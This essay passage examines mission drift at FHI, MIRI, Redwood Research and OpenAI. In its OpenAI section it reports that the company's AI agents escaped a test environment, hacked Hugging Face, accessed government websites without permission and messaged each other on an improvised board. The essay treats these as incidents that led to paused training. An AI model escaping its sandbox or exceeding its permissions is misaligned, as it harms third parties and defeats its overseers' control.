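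Oxford told Bostrom that it closed FHI because it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute. This partly agrees with Sandberg's complaint about the faculty's limited capacity for hiring. But within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a new laboratory in the same faculty for big-picture thinking about AI and human flourishing. Ough assumes that Oxford meant it to replace FHI. If he is right, the faculty had room for the subject and objected to something about FHI itself.

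The Global Priorities Institute, which also studied large questions about the future, outlived FHI in the same faculty. Ough describes it as less eccentric than FHI and easier for other academics to understand. The comparison shows that the faculty did not reject every institute of this kind, but a single case cannot show whether FHI's size or its manner mattered more.

### From the freeze to the closure

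Every former member of staff whom Ough interviewed believed that the freezes and other restrictions were meant to throttle FHI. That may be true, but an overloaded office might also have stopped hiring to limit its work. Whatever the motive, the restrictions damaged the mission. Jan Kulveit had led a project that forecast the spread of COVID-19 during the first wave, and he wanted to extend it to the whole world. A donor offered to pay, but the extension never happened because the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit would have used it to hire outside software engineers.

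FHI asked Open Philanthropy to make the case for more autonomy to Oxford's vice-chancellor. Staff told Ough that this was badly received. Open Philanthropy's wealth gave it limited leverage, because the university could do without the money for FHI more easily than FHI could do without the university's consent.

In 2021 Dafoe's team left to become an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg writes that it left to escape the faculty's restrictions and has since become one of the leading organisations in its field. By this account, the governance researchers left to continue the same work under a different employer, not because they had developed interests of their own.

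By June 2022 FHI's staff numbers had fallen back to their 2017 level. In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, a 1996 email in which he had claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. The university suspended him while it investigated, and barred him from contacting his colleagues. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. He returned to a much weaker institute. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the university closed FHI on 16 April 2024.

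The email damaged FHI's reputation, but it cannot have caused the freeze, which began more than two years earlier. The university told Bostrom that the email had played no part in the decision to close the institute. In its closing statement, FHI mentioned only "increasing administrative headwinds" and the faculty's decisions.

Staff had anticipated such trouble at a session in 2019, when they listed possible threats to FHI in a shared document and voted on them. Many named administrative problems, including a hiring freeze. Another suggestion, which received ten votes, was that too much of FHI's research ended up in private documents and had little effect. A participant told Ough that the list, too, seemed to have stayed private and had little effect.

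### Checking the stated goals for drift

The appendix to Sandberg's report gives dates for the successive goals on FHI's website. Comparing those goals with FHI's growth is a direct but limited way to check for mission drift.

| Year | Stated goal, in brief | Stage of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Understand and evaluate humanity's long-term prospects | Just founded |
| 2007 | Study how technology may change human life, and how to respond | Three researchers and a director |
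| 2011 | Clarify the choices that will shape the long-term future | First specialist in technical AI safety |
| 2016 | Study the most important considerations for humanity's future, where FHI can do most good | Before the large grants |
| 2017 | Explore what people can do now to ensure a long, flourishing future | First Open Philanthropy grant |
| 2020 | Work on big-picture questions and on ensuring a flourishing future | Just after the peak, as the freeze began |

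FHI's main change was from understanding the future to improving it. At a strategy meeting in 2011 staff described FHI as "primarily about improving the future of humanity", and in 2014 they noted that they should perhaps add "understanding". This could count as drift, since researchers who want to influence governments may become less willing to publish awkward conclusions. But most of the change came before the large grants, so the rapid growth that followed cannot explain it. Martin's school is a likelier influence, because it urged its institutes to show how their research could change the world and supported their policy work when they could.

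The goals are so broad, however, that they would have been hard to contradict. They covered work on AI, insurance and extraterrestrial life. FHI's use of the unrestricted money is better evidence of whether it kept to its mission. In 2016 it had said it would choose questions that were important, neglected and open to progress. AI governance and biological risk, the subjects of two of its new teams, fit that description well. Sandberg chose what to include in his account, but no critic whom Ough quotes accuses FHI of abandoning its purpose for money or size. Cremer's complaint was about the quality of the work.

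FHI came closest to a conflict between its mission and its own interest over whether to leave Oxford. Staff considered leaving the university altogether, moving to one of its colleges or transferring to the Faculty of Physics. According to Ough, they were reluctant to leave because they valued their association with Oxford. That association may have served the mission by helping them get a hearing in parliaments and at the United Nations, but it also gave them personal status, and the two motives are hard to separate. The governance team gave up the Oxford name and did well without it. Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

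If staff did stay for status, this would be a small example of the problem that people fear from growth. In other ways, FHI did not behave like an organisation that puts its own survival first. It neglected the people who could close it, when it could have flattered the faculty, filled in its forms and published some papers on ancient philosophy. Some of this neglect protected FHI's independence, but some of it, such as using Gmail, did not.

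FHI is therefore some evidence against the claim that growth always turns a research organisation away from its mission. It grew roughly tenfold, and its larger budget let it follow its own questions more closely. But it had its largest grant for only a few years, and the faculty restricted its hiring for most of that time. Someone who thinks drift takes ten years to develop could reasonably reply that this period was too short to show it.

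Sandberg finds some consolation in the closure. He writes that organisations can lose their mission and carry on using resources that others could use better, and that at least FHI "did not live past its time". But the university chose when FHI would end. The senior staff had spent FHI's last years looking for ways to keep it open, and the staff of an organisation that had lost its mission would probably have done the same.

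## MIRI and Redwood Research, two groups that expanded and then changed course

The worry about growth implies that a group which has hired people for a plan will find it hard to give the plan up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Redwood Research are two tests of this. MIRI, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, doubled its research team between 2017 and 2019 and meant to keep hiring, but a year later its leaders announced that the work they had hired for had mostly failed. MIRI gave up its plans for growth by choice, whereas the Future of Humanity Institute shrank because its university stopped it from hiring. Redwood Research, a younger AI safety non-profit, also expanded and then contracted.

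### A plan to grow quickly

MIRI once planned to raise its budget slowly to $3–4 million a year and then hold steady at 13 to 17 research staff. It later dropped that ceiling and set out to hire about ten research staff in two years, most of them software engineers (MIRI, 2017).

MIRI changed its mind because it thought more people could now do the work. Its older research programme, Agent Foundations, develops mathematical theory about how an intelligent system can reason about itself and the world it belongs to. That programme required people who could work independently on problems that nobody had stated clearly. The newer projects involved building software to test ideas about how to make AI systems that people can understand and direct. They grew out of ideas from MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, executive director Nate Soares and researcher Benya Fallenstein.

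MIRI (2018) explained that good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to this work, whereas before it had only known how to use "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician". It also relaxed its demand that recruits share its research taste (its sense of which problems are worth pursuing).

MIRI raised money faster than it hired people. Its 2017 fundraiser brought in about $2.5 million, twice the highest of its three targets. In December 2019, MIRI (2019) reported that eight researchers and engineers had joined and that a ninth would soon bring the research team to 20. It planned to add about ten more by the end of 2021.

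MIRI had come close to its hiring target, but at a much higher cost than it expected. In 2017 it forecast budgets of $2.8 million for 2018 and $3.5 million for 2019. MIRI (2018) put 2018 spending at $3.5 million, and spending in 2019 was around $6 million.

### Research that outsiders could not see

In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its results private unless someone made a case for releasing them. It feared that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Researchers had been holding back from new ideas until they had thought through that danger, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that the discussions would stay private. Explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders also took time.

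MIRI expected its policy of keeping research private by default to have substantial drawbacks. Recruits would be harder to attract and assess, other scientists would offer less criticism, and donors would struggle to tell whether the work deserved support. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. By 2018 it could accept them, partly because it was less short of money. The donations that paid for new staff therefore also made it easier for MIRI to do without outside judgement of their work.

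MIRI's leaders had only their own sense of progress to go on. In December 2019 Soares reported that the work was going more slowly than he had expected but steadily, that he felt less confused each week, and that he expected exciting results reasonably soon. MIRI took this as a reason to keep hiring.

Abram Demski, a theorist at MIRI during those years, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that secret research lacks the feedback public research gets. He had the impression that this slows the work significantly, though some of his colleagues believed the opposite. Demski had recently lost his job at MIRI, and nobody has measured the effect, but MIRI had predicted much the same loss when it adopted its secrecy policy.

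### An admission of failure

MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, about four times its 2016 budget. At the end of that year, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory behind it was wrong. Part of the trouble was that they thought dangerous AI might arrive before the research could finish.

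Some staff left, some tried to rescue parts of the project, and others began different experiments. MIRI also skipped its usual winter fundraiser and told donors it would make its case once its plans were more solid. It could afford to wait because it had already received about $6.4 million that year, roughly two-thirds of it from Open Philanthropy.

MIRI's mission conflicted with its self-interest here. Its leaders could have reported another year of steady progress, kept their staff and hired ten more people. Because the research was secret, hardly anyone outside could have contradicted them. The secrecy that had protected the project from criticism also makes their admission more convincing, because nobody forced them to make it.

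MIRI's structure probably made the project easier to stop. Soares ran both the organisation and the project, so he did not have to hear bad news through managers whose jobs depended on the project. MIRI described its management as "pretty flat" in 2019, and its research team had only 20 people. Its example is weak evidence of whether a laboratory with 200 people on the same project could have stopped.

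MIRI's revenue rose to $25.6 million in 2021, partly because the programmer Vitalik Buterin gave it several million dollars' worth of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The revenue figure comes from Longterm Wiki, a reference site whose figures need some caution. MIRI had more money than ever but no large project to spend it on. It spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan and writing up its views, and it did not try to enlarge its theory team. MIRI (2024) later explained that it had held no formal fundraiser since 2019 because of the support it received in those years and its reduced research ambitions.

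A group that valued size for its own sake would have spent the money on hiring. A sceptic could reply that a group devoted only to its mission might have given the money to someone who had a plan. MIRI had come close to suggesting this once before, in 2017, when it told long-standing donors that because its reserves were healthy, it was a better year than usual to consider other projects, although it added that it knew of none where extra money would do more good.

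### From research to a campaign for a halt

In 2023 MIRI settled on a new plan, which was to get governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood far better how to keep such systems safe. MIRI (2024) gave two reasons. Its leaders had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and after the release of ChatGPT the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than the leaders expected. The leaders still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan they knew of seemed worse.

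The new strategy was close to a reversal. In 2018 MIRI had written that it was "simply and only" trying to make research progress, and that outreach was not its strength. In the discussion of MIRI (2024), one reader who welcomed the new strategy wondered whether people recruited for their technical knowledge and optimism about solving alignment could do a job that required quite different skills.

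MIRI's theorists, the Agent Foundations team, left at the end of June 2024. The team predated the project that failed in 2020 and had kept working while MIRI searched for a new direction. MIRI said that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that its kind of work would produce significant results in time. The leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or letting it raise its own money under MIRI's legal status, before deciding to separate. Demski wrote more bluntly that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He also said the decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of that year.

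By December 2025, MIRI had one team to alert the world to the danger and another to work on governance, and it had published a book arguing that the race to superintelligence must stop (MIRI, 2025). It also supported what it called "a small amount" of technical alignment research by its own staff. In 2026 it launched AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis about AI.

The change of course did not make MIRI much cheaper to run. It spent about $6.5 million in 2024 and took in only $1.5 million, according to the summary of its tax filing in Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2026), so it must have drawn mainly on its reserves. In December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years, with a goal of $6 million, and later reported $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching funds. Although MIRI reversed the growth of its research team, its 2024 budget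 was still more than three times its 2016 budget, and the money now paid for different people.

### Whether MIRI kept its mission

In 2017 MIRI described its mission as ensuring that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact on the world. Its 2024 wording is similar, and MIRI says its goal has never changed. Its own account of its history shows that a wide range of work can fit that mission.

| Years | MIRI's main effort |
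|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2003 | Speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI |
| From about 2003 | Turn to the alignment problem |
| About 2006 to 2012 | Build communities concerned with existential risk and clear thinking |
| 2013 to 2016 | Develop mathematical theory and help the new field of alignment get started |
| 2017 to 2020 | Engineering-heavy alignment research |
| 2021 to 2022 | Look for a better plan |
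| From 2023 | Policy and public communication |

MIRI's founders wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. MIRI now wants governments to prevent anyone from building it. A mission broad enough to cover both aims can't be used to tell whether the organisation has drifted, so that judgement has to rest on the reasons for each change.

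Those reasons are fairly good. MIRI gave them publicly, they concern the outcome it exists to bring about, and acting on them meant losing staff and a project it had spent years on. Some of the evidence was also public, such as the release of more capable AI systems and US senators' interest in the danger. MIRI's judgement that alignment research would not be ready in time is much harder to check, and this is the point its critics disputed.

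Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, dissented in a footnote to the announcement. She agreed that a push on policy could help in the short term, but thought research was MIRI's greater strength over a longer period. In her view, the field most lacked technical arguments aimed at government scientists and AI companies.

A reader objected that there was little evidence for calling the alignment problem hopeless, since perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to it and many of them shared the same basic assumptions. The reader noted that late nineteenth-century physicists spent decades searching for the ether because they were committed to the wrong concepts, and then progress came suddenly. The reader feared that the push towards policy would leave fewer people to develop their own ideas.

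Another critic argued that if governments did halt AI development, someone would have to use the extra time to solve the remaining problems, and that MIRI was letting go of people who might do so. A MIRI employee replied that the organisation still sponsored some alignment research and was glad that Agent Foundations existed, but that its leaders had too little hope in that approach to keep supporting it.

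One supporter who valued the theorists' work wrote an open letter against MIRI's decision not to keep them, but never published it. After talking to the team, the supporter concluded that the theorists would be better off with their own budget and agenda than "crammed into an org which was not hopeful about their work".

By September 2026 Demski and Scott Garrabrant, another member of the old team, were on a new Agent Foundations team at Resolution, a non-profit whose founders include Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen writes that the team will continue in the spirit of the one at MIRI. He also considers work to delay or stop the race to superintelligence generally more important than technical research, so he shares MIRI's priorities while doing the work that MIRI dropped. Resolution, his new employer,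 is taking a very different approach from MIRI's. It argues for building a "new big organization" and hopes to automate much of its research.

On this evidence, MIRI changed its methods but kept its mission. However, it had no strong internal check in case Soares and Yudkowsky were wrong about alignment research. MIRI gave up its largest project when they lost hope in it, and parted with its theorists after they lost hope in the theorists' work. Thiergart could publish her disagreement, but it did not change the decision. Growth did not cause this weakness, because MIRI would have had the same problem with five staff.

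### Redwood's expansion and contraction

Redwood Research started in 2021. One of its founders, Buck Shlegeris, had worked at MIRI, where he was the contact for the workshops that supplied most of MIRI's recruits. MIRI also helped set up a shared office for Redwood and similar groups. Redwood grew in 2021 and 2022 and then shrank. It now works mainly on AI control, which means ways to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm.

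In its first project, Redwood Research tried to train a language model never to continue a story by describing someone getting injured. Answering public questions about their plans in 2021, the staff said they did not expect the finished process to work on the systems that really worried them, but hoped it would be a useful step. When choosing between projects, they would ask whether a type of method was likely to be a dead end. They also guessed that if Redwood was going to fail to produce anything of value, it would probably fail within its first hundred researcher-years, which is five years for a team of 20 researchers.

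Redwood's leaders were therefore thinking about when to stop before they had much to lose by stopping. This makes it easier to believe that they had good reasons for the later change of subject, but a shortage of money, a disappointing result or hasty hiring could have led to the same contraction.

Redwood had people able to lead research, so a literal lack of them is not the explanation. Daniel Ziegler, a staff member, had worked on several alignment projects at OpenAI, and other staff had published machine learning papers. Paul Christiano, who had led some of the research that Redwood took as its model, regularly advised the group. The staff thought they had the skills their projects needed, and did not believe those projects required the most accomplished researchers in the field.

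But running a familiar kind of experiment is a different job from deciding what 20 people should do next, and Redwood may have had too few people who could do the latter. Shlegeris stayed and has led the organisation's work on AI control, so it did have someone who could set a direction, though perhaps not for as many people as it had hired. It is also possible that the second idea was better than the first.

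Redwood's reported revenue fell from about $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Even if both figures match its tax filings, they would not show that it had collapsed, because US non-profits generally record an unconditional grant as revenue in the year the funder promises it. A group that wins $9 million for three years of work may report $9 million in the first year and almost nothing in the next two, while spending $3 million each year. MIRI's revenue was similarly misleading, since it peaked just after its main project had failed. The expenses and staff numbers in the filings are a better guide to whether a group has shrunk.

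### People who can direct research

Both organisations hired engineers to carry out research that a few people had designed, which works only while those few can keep up with the engineers. A research lead here means someone who can choose a worthwhile problem, notice early when the work on it is failing, and give other people useful parts of it to do.

Suppose a lead works 40 hours a week and needs three hours to direct each person well. Directing four people takes 12 hours and leaves 28 for the lead's own research. Directing 12 takes 36 and leaves four hours, so the lead almost stops doing the research that made their direction valuable.

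If a research lead protects time for their own work instead of supervising new staff, the new staff must find their own problems, and they will probably choose ones they already know how to work on. A few years later the group may have six sensible projects that nobody chose as the best way to serve the mission. Each now has staff whose jobs depend on it. On this argument, a group loses its focus when it outgrows its research leads. An unintended shortage of the leads' time comes first, and the incentive to keep existing projects follows.

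Money does little to end the shortage of leads quickly. MIRI accepted this in 2017, when it said that with ten times the funding it could recruit faster, but that beyond a certain point it would probably use the money to start separate initiatives. A group can hire a lead from elsewhere, but then another group loses one. Training new leads takes years. If each lead trains one person at a time, training takes three years, and half of the trainees succeed, then four leads become six after three years and nine after six. That is growth of about 14% a year, while MIRI's research team doubled in two years, growing about 40% a year. No group can grow that fast for long without giving each lead more people to direct.

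However, MIRI's failure does not confirm the argument. A shortage of leads could have contributed to poor execution, but it was not among the three possible explanations Soares offered. MIRI's difficulty was also nearly the opposite of lost focus. It had committed much of its research staff to three people's ideas, and most of that effort was lost when those ideas disappointed. If recruits had pursued their own projects instead, some of their work might have remained useful.

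MIRI's leaders seem to have seen this, since one option they considered in December 2020 was to become a home for several different approaches to alignment. A MIRI employee has since said that the big research push was the right bet even though it produced essentially nothing, but that the organisation's smaller and clearer projects have succeeded more often than its larger or vaguer ones. There is a good case for running several small projects with different assumptions when nobody knows which approach will succeed. But each project needs someone who can direct it, so a group short of research leads can't solve its problem by dividing its staff among more projects.

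## OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that became a large company

MIRI's leaders could give up their largest project because few people outside MIRI would lose anything if they did. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also began as a non-profit concerned about advanced AI. It now has investors, staff who own shares, and hundreds of millions of users, so many people would lose something if it decided to stop or slow down.

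### From donations to investors

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others announced OpenAI in December 2015. They said in their founding statement that OpenAI would develop AI for the good of everyone and would not have to earn a profit. Backers pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI eventually received only about $130 million in donations.

In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter that gave its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI said it would need substantial resources, and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its staff and backers. It also promised that if another careful project with similar values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it, which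 could require large sacrifices.

Donations could not pay for the computers OpenAI wanted, so in March 2019 it set up a company that could sell stakes to investors. The non-profit's board controlled the company, and investors' profits were limited. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. If a $10 million stake grew to be worth $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the non-profit would get $2 billion. Staff moved to the company and received stakes in it. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

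| Date | Step | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | First full year as a non-profit | 52 | About $11 million spent |
| 2019 | Company with capped profits | About 100 | $1 billion from Microsoft |
| Winter 2022–23 | ChatGPT becomes a success | About 375 | A reported $10 billion more from Microsoft |
| November 2023 | Board dismisses Altman | About 770 | Planned share sale values the company at $86 billion |
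| October 2025 | Public benefit corporation | A few thousand | Company worth about $500 billion |

### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the right to do this because, as Vox Media explains, it had full authority to change the company's course if it thought the company had strayed from its mission, and Altman had told Congress that he owned no equity.

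The board gave no examples of what Altman had concealed. Investors pressed for his return, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

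The staff's threat to leave for Microsoft worked because the board controlled a legal entity whose value depended on them. If they had all left, the directors would have kept the charter and the name but lost the ability to do the work. Michels described Italian socialist deputies who won their argument in much the same way in 1906, by resigning when nobody could replace them.

Staff also had money at stake, because they were about to sell some of their shares at the $86 billion valuation. A stake worth $1 million at that price might be worth nothing if the company collapsed. Signing the letter carried little risk, because Microsoft had already offered them jobs. But someone who admired Altman or thought the directors incompetent would also have signed. Since nearly everyone had a stake and nearly everyone signed, we can't tell from the letter how much the money mattered.

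According to the letter, the directors had told OpenAI's managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The staff offered this as evidence that the directors were unfit. But the directors' statement is a fair reading of the charter, which put OpenAI's duty to humanity above everything else, and a non-profit that can never close its company does not really control it. Some staff may have disagreed because of the mission itself, since if they all moved to Microsoft, they would build the same technology with no non-profit board above them.

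On another reading, the board lost because it handled the dismissal badly, and the mission had little to do with it. The directors gave Microsoft almost no warning and appointed two interim chief executives in three days. One of them, Emmett Shear, said that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale later investigated for the new board. In a summary published in March 2024, OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, said that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and criticised the old board for acting hastily and without a full inquiry.

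The directors who commissioned that review owed their seats to Altman's return, and OpenAI did not publish the full report. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later gave some of the missing examples. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund. If she is right, the dismissal did indirectly concern the mission, because a board can't hold a company to its purpose without knowing what the company is doing.

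The board was quite possibly both right to worry and bad at acting on its concerns. If it had published Toner's examples on the first day, the staff might have split. But its part-time directors had to persuade hundreds of people whose savings depended on the company, and a safeguard is weak if it works only when they make no mistakes.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The team had four years to solve the core technical problems. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

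Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the safety team they had led, ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The journalist Jeremy Kahn reported, from about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, that it never received the 20% share of computing power OpenAI had promised it and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. His sources were anonymous, and OpenAI has not published figures that would confirm or refute their account.

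The promise was weaker than it sounded, even if OpenAI meant to keep it. If the company had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, the team would get 20 units, or five a year for four years. If the company used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use each year, the team's share would fall from 5% to 0.6% by the fourth year.

OpenAI said it was moving the team's work into its other research groups. This could be a reasoned change, since a separate safety team may have little influence on how colleagues build the products. In August 2024 Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. This promise differs from the earlier one because "safety efforts" can include making a chatbot more polite or more reliable, which a company would pay for anyway, whereas work on controlling superhuman AI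 has no customers yet.

In the same month as the resignations, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former staff from these terms. Until then, former staff, the people best placed to judge whether the company was keeping to its mission, could have lost much of their wealth by criticising it.

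### What the 2025 restructuring kept

OpenAI's original restructuring plan would have ended the non-profit's control of the company. OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. In October 2025 the company became a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on investors' profits, so an investor whose $10 million stake grew to $3 billion would now keep all of it. The Fletcher School reports that the Japanese investor SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months later. In a clear case of resource dependence, SoftBank had made part of its money conditional on a change of this kind.

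The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, and the right to more if the company's value rises tenfold within 15 years. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, adds that earlier proposals would have given it only about 10–20%. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can stop the company from releasing a model.

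These rules are stronger than those of most public benefit corporations, but they need people to enforce them. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists one employee at the non-profit and $4,433 in donations. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by critics of the restructuring, found that the Foundation had since hired people to give away money, but found no public evidence that it had hired anyone to oversee the company. Until September 2026, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair, also sat on the company's board, so nearly all the directors responsible for protecting the mission from the company also helped run it.

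That month the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, who had led safety research at OpenAI before he advised Redwood, was joining its board. He appears to be the second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. The agreement with the attorneys general required a second such director by late October. His technical knowledge should help the committee ask better questions, but he is still a part-time director of an organisation that oversees thousands of people.

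### Did the mission lose the word "safely"?

In February 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. OpenAI had added the word only in 2022, according to Willison (2026), who compared the tax filings for every year from 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*. Fortune was therefore wrong to report that every earlier filing included the word, though the versions before 2022 did mention safety in other words, such as helping the world to "build safe AI technology".

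OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax return for 2024, but this is poor evidence of a new aim. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 describes a mission to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The return for 2024, which Altman signed three weeks after the restructuring, has one short sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. That sentence is almost identical to the mission in the 2018 charter, and elsewhere in the same return OpenAI still writes of AI that "safely benefits humanity".

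The other deleted phrase, which said that OpenAI felt no need to generate a financial return, matters more. OpenAI kept it in its tax filings for years after it began taking investors' money. Willison found two earlier changes that also followed what OpenAI was already doing. In 2018 it dropped its stated wish to share its plans and capabilities openly, and in 2021 it replaced the aim of helping the world build safe AI with that of developing and deploying the technology itself. Anyone watching only the wording would have noticed each change after the important decisions had been made.

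### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI also did several things that cost it money. On 21 July it disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August it announced new safeguards and said it would slow its training of new models in the meantime. It restarted its largest training run ten days later and released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, in September.

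More incidents then came to light, including cases of agents accessing government websites without permission. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". On 28 September it held back an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour.

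These decisions fit the mission, but a company that cared only about money might have made them too. Suppose releasing a model now would earn an extra $300 million but carried a 10% chance of another break-in, which would cost $5 billion in lawsuits, lost customers and a delayed sale of shares to the public. The expected loss is $500 million, so the company would do better to wait. OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner.

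Shelving one model also did OpenAI only limited harm. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that the company had introduced two other GPT-6 models the week before and promised more soon. Public pressure was unusually strong too. OpenAI announced the decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington.

The best evidence of OpenAI's motives is what it did before the public knew about its agents' behaviour. Not For Private Gain gives the dates. From 12 May, agents were exchanging messages on an improvised board. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking skills but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July. OpenAI learned that its models had attacked Hugging Face only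 after Hugging Face announced the attack.

OpenAI carried on while the warnings were private and slowed down once they were public. This looks like a response to pressure, but new information could explain part of it. The people who saw a crashed server in July did not know that the agents would go on to attack another company. By August they knew, and an organisation devoted to its mission would also have become more careful.

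Fear of a California law does not explain OpenAI's August slowdown. The state can penalise OpenAI for breaking the safety framework it published to comply with that law, but this framework, unlike the company's older and stricter one, does not include a commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger. OpenAI therefore did more than the enforceable framework required when it paused some of the work on Astra. It still faced other legal risks, since Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police.

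Kolter provided better evidence of concern for the mission when he testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said that the safety committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, that its questions had delayed other models, and that nobody had resisted. The public did not know about these delays, so OpenAI gained no credit by agreeing to them. But he did not say how long they lasted, and a three-day delay would prove much less than a three-month one.

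Altman has also joined calls for the whole industry to slow down. This is much easier for OpenAI to support than a pause of its own, because if every company waits, none loses customers to the others. A harder test would be a long pause by OpenAI while a competitor releases a better model and newspapers have stopped covering the issue.

### Good intentions and convenient arguments

Richard Ngo worked on safety at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and joined OpenAI in 2021. In *What just happened?* (2026), he argues that people who joined these companies to make AI safe did much to make it more powerful. He blames motivated reasoning, the habit of finding arguments for what one already wants to do, and a reluctance to criticise powerful people. The size of the organisations plays almost no part in his account.

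Ngo thinks the trouble began when researchers started to justify projects by their likely effect on the future. The future could go in many ways, so a clever person can nearly always imagine one in which a favourite project helps. The same person may also want money, prestige or a sense of importance. Ngo writes that prestige was a large part of why he himself joined OpenAI.

He gives several examples from OpenAI:

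- Dario Amodei, who later left with colleagues to found Anthropic, argued that safety researchers needed language models good enough to discuss human values with. He led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised processors.
- Christiano, Leike, Amodei and Geoffrey Irving developed a method in which people rate a model's answers and training then favours the kind they prefer. They saw it as a first step towards supervising systems cleverer than their supervisors. It also made the models much more pleasant to use.
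- By 2021 John Schulman was working on WebGPT, which let a model search the internet. He thought that a model able to look things up would be more honest, and several alignment researchers joined him. A member of the team told Ngo that ChatGPT was "WebGPT minus the Web".

Another popular argument for faster AI research concerned an "overhang". If computers keep improving while research stands still, a later discovery may exploit all the added computing power at once and cause a sudden, dangerous leap. Faster research now would use up the easy discoveries and make later progress smoother. The argument works only if something else, such as the supply of chips, limits progress later. Ngo complains that people sped up whatever they liked and assumed that some other limit would remain. He remembers Altman making this argument in 2022 or 2023. When Ngo heard that Altman wanted to raise enormous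 sums for chip factories, which would remove the limit, he concluded that Altman had never been sincere.

Ngo describes in detail what people worked on, and he was there for some of it, but his account of their motives is harder to check. He says little distinguishes their work from what a far-sighted person who wanted only more powerful AI would have done. That is a good reason to doubt the label "safety research", but it also fits people who meant well and were wrong.

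One reply to the essay pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI had praised a follow-up paper on training with human ratings when it appeared. Yudkowsky had no job at OpenAI to protect and rarely praised its work. Ngo called this information surprising and useful, and said it moved him a little towards thinking the research had been a reasonable bet at the time.

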